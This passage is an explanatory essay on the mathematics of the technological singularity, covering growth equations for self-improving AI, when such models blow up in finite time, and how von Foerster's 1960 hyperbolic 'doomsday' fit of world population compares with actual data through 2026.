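# Is the technological singularity a sound mathematical idea? Growth models of machine intelligence and their physical limits

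## What "singularity" means in mathematics, physics and writing about AI

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future time when machine intelligence begins to improve itself and advances so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the name in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function has no value, often because it goes to infinity there. Some models of self-improving AI have a singularity in this strict sense, because the modelled capability becomes infinite on a particular date. Most popular accounts instead use the word for very rapid change, or for a future nobody can foresee. An argument that refutes one of these versions often doesn't refute the others.

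### Four growth curves

The standard example of a function with a singularity is 1/(t* − t), where t is the current time in years and t* is a fixed date. The function equals 1 with a year to go, 10 with a tenth of a year to go, and 1,000 with a thousandth of a year to go. It passes every level, however high, before t*. At t*, the formula requires dividing by zero, so the function has no value there. Mathematicians call this behavior blow-up, and they call growth of this particular shape hyperbolic.

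Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. A logistic curve starts out almost exponentially and then levels off at a ceiling. In the table, all four curves start at 1 and initially grow at about 10% a year. The hyperbola's t* is year 10, and the logistic curve's ceiling is 100.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
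| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.72 | 2.67 | no value |
| 50 | 6 | 148 | 60 | – |
| 100 | 11 | 22,026 | 99.6 | – |

The hyperbola's first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter, with each taking half as long as the one before. These times sum to ten years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before t*. The exponential takes 6.9 years for every doubling. The logistic curve stays within 2% of the exponential for the first decade, so it would be hard to tell from that decade's data that a ceiling exists, let alone where it is.

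An exponential has no singularity, as the physicist Richard Jones points out in *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*. For a trend like Moore's law, the long-running doubling of computing power every 18 to 24 months, to produce one, the percentage growth rate would have to keep rising. It would also have to rise fast enough, since some super-exponential curves never reach infinity in a finite time. Jones offers the industrial revolution as a comparison. The rate of technological change rose and then settled at the higher value, so there was an acceleration but no singularity.

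### What physicists do with infinities

Physicists run into singularities in their theories fairly often, and many take an infinity as a sign that the theory is being used outside the range where it works. Jones gives an example from polymer physics. Sam Edwards, who founded the field, treated a long-chain molecule as a thread that wiggles at every scale, and his equations produced infinities. This did not worry him, because real chains are made of atoms and stop wiggling at the atomic scale, and the theory works very well above that scale.

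The astrophysicist Piet Hut gives the atom as a similar example in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017), a note from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In an early model, electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the sun. But a circling charge radiates energy, so on this model every electron should crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, reaching zero distance and infinite attraction. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, not that atoms collapse, and over the next few decades they built quantum theory.

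Hut's argument is looser when he applies this lesson to technology. His main example, Moore's law, is an exponential, which contains no division by zero and so never gives the warning sign that physicists look for. His remaining objection is that nobody should extend a trend past the range where it has held, which is reasonable but has nothing to do with singularities. Even when a model does produce an infinity, the infinity alone doesn't show how early the model fails. The planetary model of the atom was wrong from the first instant. General relativity probably breaks down only near the very centre of a black hole, and it is right that black holes exist.

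### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word entered the discussion of technology through an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his fellow mathematician about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The recollection is a single sentence that gives no date and doesn't mention thinking machines. In complex analysis, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, rather than simply heading for infinity. Ulam does not say whether von Neumann meant the term in this technical sense.

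The idea of the feedback loop came from the statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 passage that Vinge quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with or without human help.

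Good gave no growth equation in that passage, but he needed one to justify the word "unquestionably". Suppose the first redesign adds 50 points on some scale of ability, the second 25, the third 12.5, and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, as Good requires, but the total gain never exceeds 100 points, however many redesigns there are.

Vinge added the limit of prediction. Once intelligence greater than human drives progress, Vinge argued, it will create still greater intelligence "on a still-shorter time scale", and humanity will reach "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge reported that writers of hard science fiction already felt an opaque wall across the future, because their most careful extrapolations led to things they could not imagine. Vinge would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. The essay has no quantitative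 model, as Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* notes. If new technology shortens the time to the next doubling, the result may be a singularity or only acceleration, depending on how quickly the doubling time falls.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the curves explicitly exponential. *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, describes a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil explains the name with the function 1/x, but says that his own growth rates stay finite and that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture". In one of his best-known estimates, the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century brings roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the pace of the early 2000s. The figure can be reconstructed by adding ten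 decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times that pace, which gives 20,460 years. The same rule gives about a thousand times more progress in the following century, but the amount remains finite at every date.

Readers still merge the two ideas. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on a University of Southern California site, gives Kurzweil's dates as 2029 for AI that can do everything a human can and 2045 for the technological singularity. It explains the name by comparison with a function that shoots off toward infinity, but it also attributes to Kurzweil an exponential trend, which would remain finite at every date.

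### Infinite, fast and unpredictable

"Singularity" can therefore mean that growth becomes infinite, that it becomes very fast, or that nobody can predict what comes after it. These claims need not all be true together. The function 1/(t* − t) becomes infinite as t approaches t*, but the formula gives its exact value at every moment before t*. A bank account that paid 1,000% interest would grow very fast, but its balance would stay finite and predictable.

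A system can be unpredictable without growing. Sandberg describes a market model in which the price and quantity of a product adjust to each other in turns. For some settings of supply and demand, the model is chaotic, so tiny uncertainties about the starting point increase until a forecast is worthless, even though the price stays bounded.

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, some of which conflict. One is the midpoint of a logistic curve, where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. Another requires no acceleration at all. If machine intelligence rises linearly from a very low start, it may attract little notice for decades and then quickly cross the narrow range between a dull human and a brilliant one, which would shock people even though the rate of progress had not changed. Sandberg also lists literally infinite progress, but remarks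 that "few, if any, hold this to be plausible".

### The case against the exponential story

No point on an exponential curve is special, according to the writer Kevin Kelly in *The Singularity Is Always Near*. If you plot 30 years of exponential growth, the curve looks like a wall at the right-hand edge. If you plot another ten years, the old wall looks much flatter and a new one appears at the new edge, so the wall always seems to be at the present, whenever you draw the plot.

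Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, conceded that an exponential "looks the same everywhere". He was comparing the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, rather than to the infinity inside. But he argued that the same proportional growth can matter more at one level than at another. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, a few thousand scientists cared. A decade later, the doubling from 10 million to 20 million looked identical on a logarithmic plot but changed far more. This is a fair answer, though it defines the singularity by its effects on society rather than by the shape of the curve. Dating it would require knowing which level of capability transforms society, and that can't be worked out from the growth rate.

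In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (2018), the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten argues that exponential growth is not enough to make a singularity. Such growth is common and often unremarkable. Savings at 1% interest grow exponentially, but take about 70 years to double. Rapid growth isn't enough either. Felten estimates that computing power improved roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades, which mattered a great deal but left human existence recognisably the same.

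Felten also claims, too strongly, that a literal singularity has no theoretical basis and that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Sandberg's survey includes economic growth models in which even slightly increasing returns are enough to cause blow-up. In a comment under Felten's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that the growth rate of world population rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Population therefore grew faster than exponentially over a long period, regardless of what happened afterwards.

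Felten makes a stronger argument in a follow-up post. For over 30 years, he observes, the ratings of the best chess programs rose nearly linearly while their hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. Designing AI may be similar. If the speed of improvement is proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence after a time T grows roughly like T log T, only slightly faster than linearly, and Good's intelligence explosion never starts. Felten finds such diminishing returns very plausible and puts the burden of proof on those who disagree. The argument rightly focuses on the strength of the feedback, but it relies on analogy, and chess ratings are themselves a logarithmic scale, so the straight line is partly a result of how chess skill is measured.

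In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects mainly to extrapolation. He also doubts that technology has sped up in the first place. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and an 80% fall in child mortality in industrialised countries, and he thinks his own lifetime compares poorly. That comparison depends heavily on which inventions one counts. His better objection is that, even if progress has accelerated, predictions of a technological singularity extend the pattern without explaining why it should persist. Moore's law held partly because chipmakers adopted it as their road map and spent vast sums to keep to it. Nothing guarantees similar progress in medicine, where a chip can take many more measurements from a drop of blood but doctors still need the biology to interpret them.

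Nordmann's objection is strongest against a curve drawn through past data. It is weaker against a model that derives the acceleration from a mechanism, because a critic can dispute the model's stated assumptions. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) argues that the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis lack support. Thorstad defines the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, which does not require intelligence to become infinite.

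### What modellers mean by a model that blows up

Some people still write equations with a true singularity, but they expect the model to stop matching reality before t*. They claim only that it fits a substantial part of the path better than an equally simple alternative. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is unsure whether anyone in the field believes the infinity will happen.

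A growth model can be accurate for most of its range even if the infinity it predicts never arrives. If some limit halts the hyperbola in the table at 1,000 times its starting level, growth stops at year 9.99, and the model has correctly described a thousandfold rise over nearly the whole decade. A limit that set in gradually would make the model inaccurate a little sooner. If the limit is only 3 times the starting level, growth stops before year 7 and there is no explosion. The model's usefulness therefore depends on how far the limit is above the starting level, which the equation doesn't specify.

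Sandberg defends such models on similar grounds, arguing that a highly simplified model need not hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity has singularities too, and people judge it by how well it describes the motions they can observe. Sandberg is replying to some economists who choose equations that exclude explosive growth because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible.

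In recent growth models of AI, the quantity that grows is often some form of research capacity. Compute is the amount of calculation available for training AI systems, running them or experimenting with them. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability obtained per unit of compute. Ord describes how modellers multiply the two to get AI labour. If efficiency doubles and the chips stay the same, a laboratory can run twice as many artificial researchers, which can then look for further efficiency gains.

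"Takeoff" usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and people describe it by its speed and smoothness. A takeoff can be fast without a singularity. For example, if capability grows exponentially and doubles every month, it increases about 4,000-fold in a year.

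## How a growth equation reaches infinity in finite time

Most growth models of self-improving AI are built around one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The feedback exponent p describes how strongly capability speeds up its own growth. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p. At p = 0, a better system improves no faster than a worse one. At p = 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, so the percentage growth rate stays constant. When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate increases as A rises.

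### Solving the equation

To solve the equation, put everything involving A on one side, A^(−p) dA = k dt, and integrate from a starting level A0 at time zero. For any p other than 1 this gives

A^(1−p) = A0^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt

If p is below 1, the right-hand side rises in a straight line forever. A then grows roughly like a power of time, such as t² when p is 0.5 or t^10 when p is 0.9. Every exponential eventually overtakes such a curve.

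If p equals 1, the equation becomes dA/A = k dt. Integrating gives log A = log A0 + kt, where log is the natural logarithm, so A = A0·e^(kt), which is ordinary exponential growth.

If p is above 1, the left-hand side is 1/A^(p−1), which shrinks as capability grows. The right-hand side is now a straight line sloping downwards, and such a line has to reach zero. When 1/A^(p−1) gets to zero, A is infinite. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the date:

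t* = A0^(1−p) / (k(p − 1))

With A0 = 1 and k = 0.5 per year, growth starts at 50% a year and t* is 2/(p − 1) years.

| p | First doubling (years) | Millionfold growth (years) | Singularity (year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 3,996 | none |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 59.6 | none |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 29.6 | none |
| 1 | 1.39 | 27.6 | none |
| 1.01 | 1.38 | 25.8 | 200 |
| 1.1 | 1.34 | 15.0 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 1.17 | 4.0 | 4 |

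Near p = 1, a tiny change in p can decide whether the model ever reaches infinity while hardly affecting growth up to a millionfold gain. Lowering p from 1.01 to 1 changes the last column from year 200 to never, but it delays the first doubling by less than two days and millionfold growth by less than two years. These delays are short because, at p = 1.01, capability has to rise about 10^30-fold before the percentage growth rate doubles.

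In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) shows how exponential growth is related to growth that reaches infinity in finite time. He writes the exponent as (n + 1)/n and sets both k and the starting value to 1. The solution is (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. As n increases, the exponent approaches 1, the singularity comes later, and the solution approaches the exponential e^t. Moravec had been surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity.

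In *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994), the economist Robert Solow did a similar calculation for a national economy. Suppose a country invests a tenth of its output, its capital stock is about equal to a year's output, and output is proportional to capital to the power 1.05. A 20% increase in capital then raises output by just over 21%, a departure from proportionality that might be too small to detect in data. Output still becomes infinite in about 200 years. With an exponent of about 1.00001, that would take a million years.

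Solow made this point to criticize a family of growth models that produce steady growth only if the exponent is exactly 1, not to make a forecast. He thought one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect that value. The same objection applies to the assumption that AI progress will stay exactly exponential because it looks exponential now.

### The test for any growth law

Nothing guarantees that the speed of improvement is a power of A. The general version of the equation is dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function. Climbing a small step dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from A0 to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

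t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

For a singularity to occur, the function f must stay positive at every level from A0 upwards, because growth stops at any level where f is zero. The integral must also converge, meaning that its value is finite. Mathematicians associate this second requirement with William Osgood, and we call it Osgood's condition below.

Growth in A can be divided into doublings. Each doubling takes the same time for an exponential, where f(A) = A, and half as long as the previous one for the hyperbola 1/(t* − t), where f(A) = A². For some functions between these two, the doublings keep getting shorter, but not quickly enough for their total time to be finite.

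The standard example is f(A) = A log A. If A starts at 2 and time is measured in years, the successive doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 years. The nth doubling takes roughly 1/n years, and the sum of 1/n grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the logarithm is squared, giving f(A) = A(log A)², the doublings take 0.72, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.07 years, and all of them together take 1.44 years, so A reaches infinity in finite time.

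The A log A equation can also be solved exactly. Let u = log A. Then du/dt = (dA/dt)/A = log A = u, so u grows exponentially, and A is the exponential of an exponential:

A(t) = A0^(e^t)

Starting capability has to be above 1, because at exactly 1 the logarithm is zero and growth never begins. From 2, capability reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and nearly 5 × 10^44 after five, but it remains finite on every date.

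Ord offers one reason to expect this form. Let A be the number of AI researchers working on AI, and suppose each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another. Their total contribution is then proportional to A log A. Kurzweil had broken down the value of a network in the same way in a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec, which Sandberg quotes. But he preferred the form partly because it avoids infinity, which is a poor reason to choose a growth law. Ord concedes that the range of functions between exponential and singular growth is narrow. If researchers duplicate one another's work, or if ideas get harder to find, the total might instead be proportional to A^0.95 log A, and growth would eventually fall behind every exponential.

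Capability also need not grow much before a singularity. If f(A) = e^A, the solution is A = −log(t* − t). With time in years, capability is 0 a year before t* and only 13.8 about half a minute before it. Almost all the growth comes in the final instant, and any limit on real machines would prevent it. Whether a growth law has a singularity is therefore a separate question from whether it produces large gains in a useful amount of time.

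### Why measurements over a finite range can't decide

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that growth can be super-exponential without being singular. Suppose a measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If this pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. In the power-law equation, by contrast, a rising growth rate always means a singularity.

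The second consequence is a bigger problem for forecasters. Osgood's condition depends on f at every level up to infinity, but measurements cover only the levels AI has already reached.

Fitting a power law to growth data can predict a singularity where none exists. Suppose that capability follows dA/dt = A log A, with time in years, and that a forecaster fits a power law around the current level. The fitted exponent p is 1 + 1/log A, which is 1.14 when A is 1,000 and 1.07 when A is a million. Because p is always above 1, the fitted curve has a singularity. The time left before it is 1/((p − 1)g), where g is the current growth rate. Here p − 1 is 1/log A and g is log A, so the time left is exactly one year. A forecaster who repeats the fit at any later date will again find the singularity exactly one year away.

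The trend in the exponent is not enough to tell whether growth leads to a singularity. The exponent falls towards 1 under A log A, which has no singularity, but also under A(log A)², which has one. A singularity can also follow a long period of exponential growth. If f(A) equals A up to a billion and rises like A² afterwards, every measurement below a billion will show exponential growth, yet capability will become infinite in finite time.

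Ord therefore treats a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. He adds that behaviour near the borderline depends on fine differences, while measurements of intelligence are rough. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving AI, similarly notes that an experiment in which a system gets better at improving its successors over a few generations doesn't show that the acceleration will last.

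I think the practical question is how long it would take to go from today's level to a thousand or a million times that level, which has a finite answer. That time is the same integral with a finite upper limit, so it depends only on f within that range. It also varies smoothly as p crosses 1, as the table shows. Estimates of the exponent are therefore useful for calculating this time, even though we can't use them to determine whether the curve has a singularity.

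### Adding compute, data, energy and capital

In the equation so far, the speed of improvement depends only on capability. In practice, better AI also requires chips, data, electricity and money. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) includes these resources in the conditions for blow-up. In its model, the speed of improvement is Φ(I) × Z, where I is capability and Z is effective effort, a product of powers of compute, data, energy and algorithmic efficiency. Φ(I) is the improvement per unit of effort at capability I.

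If resources grow with capability, they add to the total exponent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that better software alone gives an exponent of 0.7, and that the speed of improvement also rises with the square root of compute. With a fixed stock of chips, the total exponent is 0.7 and there is no singularity. If compute rises in proportion to capability, it adds 0.5, which brings the total to 1.2 and produces a singularity. A modeller therefore can't work out the total exponent from software progress alone.

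The paper first adds up the response of each resource to capability, which is correct, but later substitutes the response of each resource to capital. The two are equal only if capital rises in proportion to capability.

Jafari and colleagues also prove that limits on power and bandwidth can exclude a singularity. A data centre can process only so many bits a second, which caps Z. But the proof also requires the integral of 1/Φ to diverge, as it does when Φ grows no faster than I. If Φ grew like I², a constant flow of effort would still produce infinite capability in finite time. A power cap limits how many bits a machine handles, while Φ describes how much the machine gains from handling them. The result therefore depends on an assumption about learning as well as on the physical limit, and the paper has no measurements of Φ.

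The financial part has a similar weakness. The paper assumes that chip and power prices rise, that faster construction costs more, and that borrowing is capped, and it concludes that capital grows at most exponentially. This bound treats maximum profit as a function of capital alone. But in the same model, output can also rise with capability, so the bound omits part of the feedback loop it is meant to limit.

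Some of the mathematics needs repair:

- The paper's standard capability scale has a maximum, which a system reaches when its errors fall to the lowest achievable level. Capability on that scale can't go to infinity. Using the logarithm of the error above the minimum would fix this.
- One of the two upper bounds on the blow-up time is negative. It covers systems that start below the level at which strong feedback begins, and the stated assumptions don't guarantee that such a system ever gets to that level.
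- In one example, capital becomes infinite on a finite date, and the paper says that capability stays finite if the feedback exponent is 1 or less. But the paper also says that the total boost from compute is infinite by that date, and in that case capability becomes infinite too.

The basic theorem still holds. If capability I grows at a rate of at least aI^p from the start, where a > 0 and p > 1, it reaches infinity no later than I(0)^(1−p)/(a(p − 1)), the date derived above.

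The proposed safety test worries me more. An operator would estimate the feedback exponent from benchmark records and check whether it is significantly above 1. If it isn't, and if the limits on resources and Φ also hold, the operator can use the framework to certify that there will be no singularity. But noisy data make it harder to find a significant result, so worse measurements make this part of the certificate easier to obtain. The operator also has to estimate Φ from a finite record and then assume that the pattern continues to infinity, which no finite record can establish.

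### Is the mathematics unsound?

To object that any model predicting infinite capability must be mathematically defective would conflate two different faults. This objection would be stronger than Felten's complaint about the word "singularity".

A model is inconsistent if its assumptions can't all be true. The capability scale above makes a model inconsistent because the scale has a maximum, but by the theorem it would grow to infinity. The equation dA/dt = kA^p is mathematically sound. For any positive starting level, it has exactly one solution, which is finite at every moment before t* and can't be extended to t* or beyond.

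People can go wrong by using a consistent model outside the range where it describes the world. If A stands for calculations per second, no machine will ever have an infinite amount of it, so the equation must fail before t*. Exponential models eventually fail too, though people use them because they work for a while. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a continuous rate of 50% a year passes 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, in 368 years. As Sandberg points out, even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains volume only as the cube of time, so growth that depends on physical resources can't remain exponential.

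Sandberg also considers models that must hold for all time. For this, the economists Hakenes and Irmen required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never have been zero at a finite date in the past. In the power-law equation, exponents above 1 break the first rule and exponents below 1 break the second, so only p = 1 satisfies both. Solow thought nobody should count on this knife-edge value, although Hakenes and Irmen took their first rule from a later work of his. I find it more reasonable to drop the demand that the equation work forever than to conclude that p must be exactly 1.

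A hyperbolic model can still be defended as accurate up to a ceiling far above the starting level. In the table's p = 1.5 case, t* falls at year 4, and capability has already risen a millionfold a day and a half before then. An exponential with the same starting growth rate takes 27.6 years to rise as far. Ord adds that a hyperbola will probably stop fitting at an earlier date than an exponential would, though not necessarily at a lower level of capability.

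Anyone who uses this defence can't treat t* as the date of an event, since the model has failed by then. They also have to say in advance how far the model should hold and why, because if they change the range after each failure, no observation could count against their claim. Within that range, the hyperbola has to fit better than the alternatives, including A log A and an exponential whose growth rate rises for a while and then settles. All of these equations assume that each gain feeds back instantly, but real improvements come in steps that take time.

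## What happened to hyperbolic curves fitted to human history

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in *Science* in November 1960, fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. The physicist Heinz von Foerster wrote it with two of his students at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Their curve became infinite in late 2026. That date has now passed, so this is one of the few singularity forecasts that can be checked against the outcome.

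### The doomsday equation

Biologists often assume that crowding slows population growth, because more animals compete for the same food. Growth then follows a logistic curve. Von Foerster's team thought humans were an exception because people communicate and cooperate. A larger population can organise itself better against hunger, disease and other hazards, so its percentage growth rate should rise with its size. If N is the population, and a and k are constants, this gives

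dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

This is the power-law equation from the previous section, with a feedback exponent p of 1 + 1/k. The team collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the constants that fitted them best. The result was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The fitted k of 0.99 makes p almost exactly 2, so a doubling of the population doubles its percentage growth rate. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%, which is a close fit for such rough data.

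"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also calculates how accurately earlier rulers could have dated doomsday with the same method. Charlemagne could have dated it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper extrapolates only 4% beyond its last data point, and so gives its own date a margin of about ten years. But that 4% is a share of calendar time. Along the fitted curve, population doubles about five times between the year 0 and 1958, and infinitely many times between 1958 and doomsday.

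The stated error on the date was plus or minus five and a half years, or 2021 to 2032. *The New York Times* reported in 1960 that von Foerster had looked for a suitable day near the middle of that range and found a Friday the 13th, according to a *Science* news story quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). The day was also his birthday. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek* in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

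The joke probably extended beyond the choice of day. The historian Alan MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, draws on von Foerster's papers and notes that he had trained as a magician. An early plan had humanity "choke" to death, before the authors settled on "be squeezed". MacEachern reads the paper as a case for deliberately lowering the birth rate. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing it with von Foerster, who described it as a tongue-in-cheek way of saying that humanity should act before finite resources forced it to. Von Foerster's paper proposed a kind of population thermostat that would hold the average family to slightly more than two children.

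### Roughly right for thirty years, then wrong by a factor of three

The table shows the formula's mid-year values next to United Nations estimates, in billions. The third column shows a simple alternative, exponential growth from the actual 1960 population at 1.9% a year, roughly the average rate for the 1950s.

| Year | Doomsday formula | Exponential at 1.9% | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
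| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 9.3 | 7.9 |

The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time. But for three decades it was never more than about 11% below the actual population. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups from *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The formula overtook the actual population only around 1994, halfway to its predicted doomsday date.

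Even in the years when the hyperbola forecast population well, it did no better than the exponential. Population didn't quite double between 1960 and 1994, and the two curves can look alike over such a short period. The hyperbola fits earlier population better. Extended back a thousand years from 1960, the 1.9% exponential implies a world population of about 20 people.

The agreement in population also hid the formula's earlier failure to match the growth rate. The formula's growth rate rises from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990 and over 15% in 2020. The real rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, then fell to about 1.7% by 1990 and below 1% by 2020. The formula's rate overtook the real one in the mid-1970s, but the real population had started out ahead, so the formula's total took almost two more decades to catch up.

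A calculation by the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner shows how they could have used the growth rate to estimate the time left before the singularity. When p is 2, that time in years is one divided by the annual growth rate, written as a decimal. Von Hoerner's figures for 1972 imply growth of 1.87% a year, so he got 54 years, which again gives 2026. The same calculation gives 2049 with the 1990 growth rate and roughly 2130 with the 2020 one. In both intervals, the predicted date moved later by more years than had passed.

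### The missing term

Critics in 1960 pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. This rules out an infinite population, but on von Foerster's curve the doubling time doesn't get that short until mid-2025, when there would be about 120 billion people. A tighter biological limit comes from the fastest-growing countries. Kenya's population growth peaked at about 4% a year, and on the curve the whole world would have reached that rate in 2002.

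Growth departed from the curve long before either limit mattered. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for couples choosing to have smaller families. That is true of the equation but less fair to the paper, which recommended smaller families. The equation treats births as depending on how well people can survive. For most of history that was a reasonable approximation, since better farming meant more children lived. In the twentieth century, richer and better-educated parents with access to contraception had fewer children, even though they could have fed more. Demographers call the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition.

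Technology kept improving, but the feedback loop broke because better technology stopped leading to more people. No one could have predicted this from the quantities in the equation.

### Turning the curve upside down

The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeats the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. His main tool is a plot of 1/N instead of N. If population follows the hyperbola N = C/(t* − t), where C is a constant, then

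1/N = (t* − t)/C

This is a straight line that slopes down and reaches zero at t*. An exponential on the same plot flattens out and never touches zero. The method makes a hyperbola easy to recognise and gives its singularity date without an initial guess. It also shows when growth slows, because the points start to rise above the line.

Yakovenko finds that one hyperbola does not fit all of history. Population grew roughly exponentially until about 3000 BCE, then a little faster than exponentially until about 1700. The absolute speed of growth then roughly quadrupled, and from 1700 to 2000 the plot of 1/N, where N is population, is close to a straight line that reaches zero in 2030. The slower curve that fits the earlier period has its singularity in 3130. On these data, a forecaster in 1700 would have placed doomsday eleven centuries later than a forecaster in 2000. This is hard to reconcile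 with the claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years, although the two papers also use different estimates of past populations.

After 2000, the points rise above the line. Yakovenko replaces the straight line with a curve that approaches zero and then turns back:

1/N = √((t* − t)² + τ²) / C

Here τ is a cutoff time. Long before t*, the τ² term is negligible and the formula is the old hyperbola. Near t*, that term keeps 1/N above zero, so N peaks at C/τ instead of going to infinity. With C at 263 billion person-years and τ at 32 years, the formula gives a peak population of 8.23 billion in 2030.

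The world population has already passed that peak. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) gives a figure of about 8.3 billion for October 2026, based on UN data. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, but the forecast probably fails on those too. The World Bank figure for 2023 was 8.06 billion, and adding 70 million people a year, roughly the recent increase, gives about 8.27 billion for 2026.

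The fitted curve gets the growth rate wrong, which is more serious than its error of 1% or 2% in the total. It has population growing by about 0.4% in 2026, less than half the real rate, and puts the fastest percentage growth in 1998, some thirty years after the actual peak. Because the formula is symmetrical around 2030, it also predicts a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062, an average loss of 75 million people a year. That symmetry comes from the function Yakovenko borrowed from quantum physics, and no evidence about births or deaths supports it.

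Demographers expect a later and higher peak. Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026) reports a UN forecast of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. A newer projection by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a colleague puts the peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻. Yakovenko accepts that the peak could come a decade or two after 2030 and argues that this would hardly matter on the scale of human history. That is reasonable for a claim that hyperbolic growth has ended, but a delay of two decades would be more than half the cutoff time that sets the height of the peak.

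A good fit to past data is weak evidence about whether growth will become infinite. Zaccone and Trachenko's *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model* (2025) compares two curves for the period from 1929 to 1978: a super-exponential that stays finite at every date, and a solution of their own equation that becomes infinite, possibly as early as 2053. The two curves agree fairly well over that period. To describe growth since about 1970, the two physicists have to change the sign of the equation's main constant, and the equation doesn't predict when that change will happen.

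### From population to the economy

Von Foerster attributed the hyperbola to cooperation. Yakovenko attributes its most recent part to fossil fuels, because atmospheric carbon dioxide and population rose in proportion from 1700 to 2000. The economist Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), attributed the hyperbola to larger populations having more ideas.

Kremer's basic model has three parts:

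- Output depends on technology, labour and a fixed amount of land.
- When people become richer than subsistence, they have more surviving children, until income per person falls back. Population is therefore as large as technology allows.
- Each person has the same small chance of inventing something that others can use, so technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to population.

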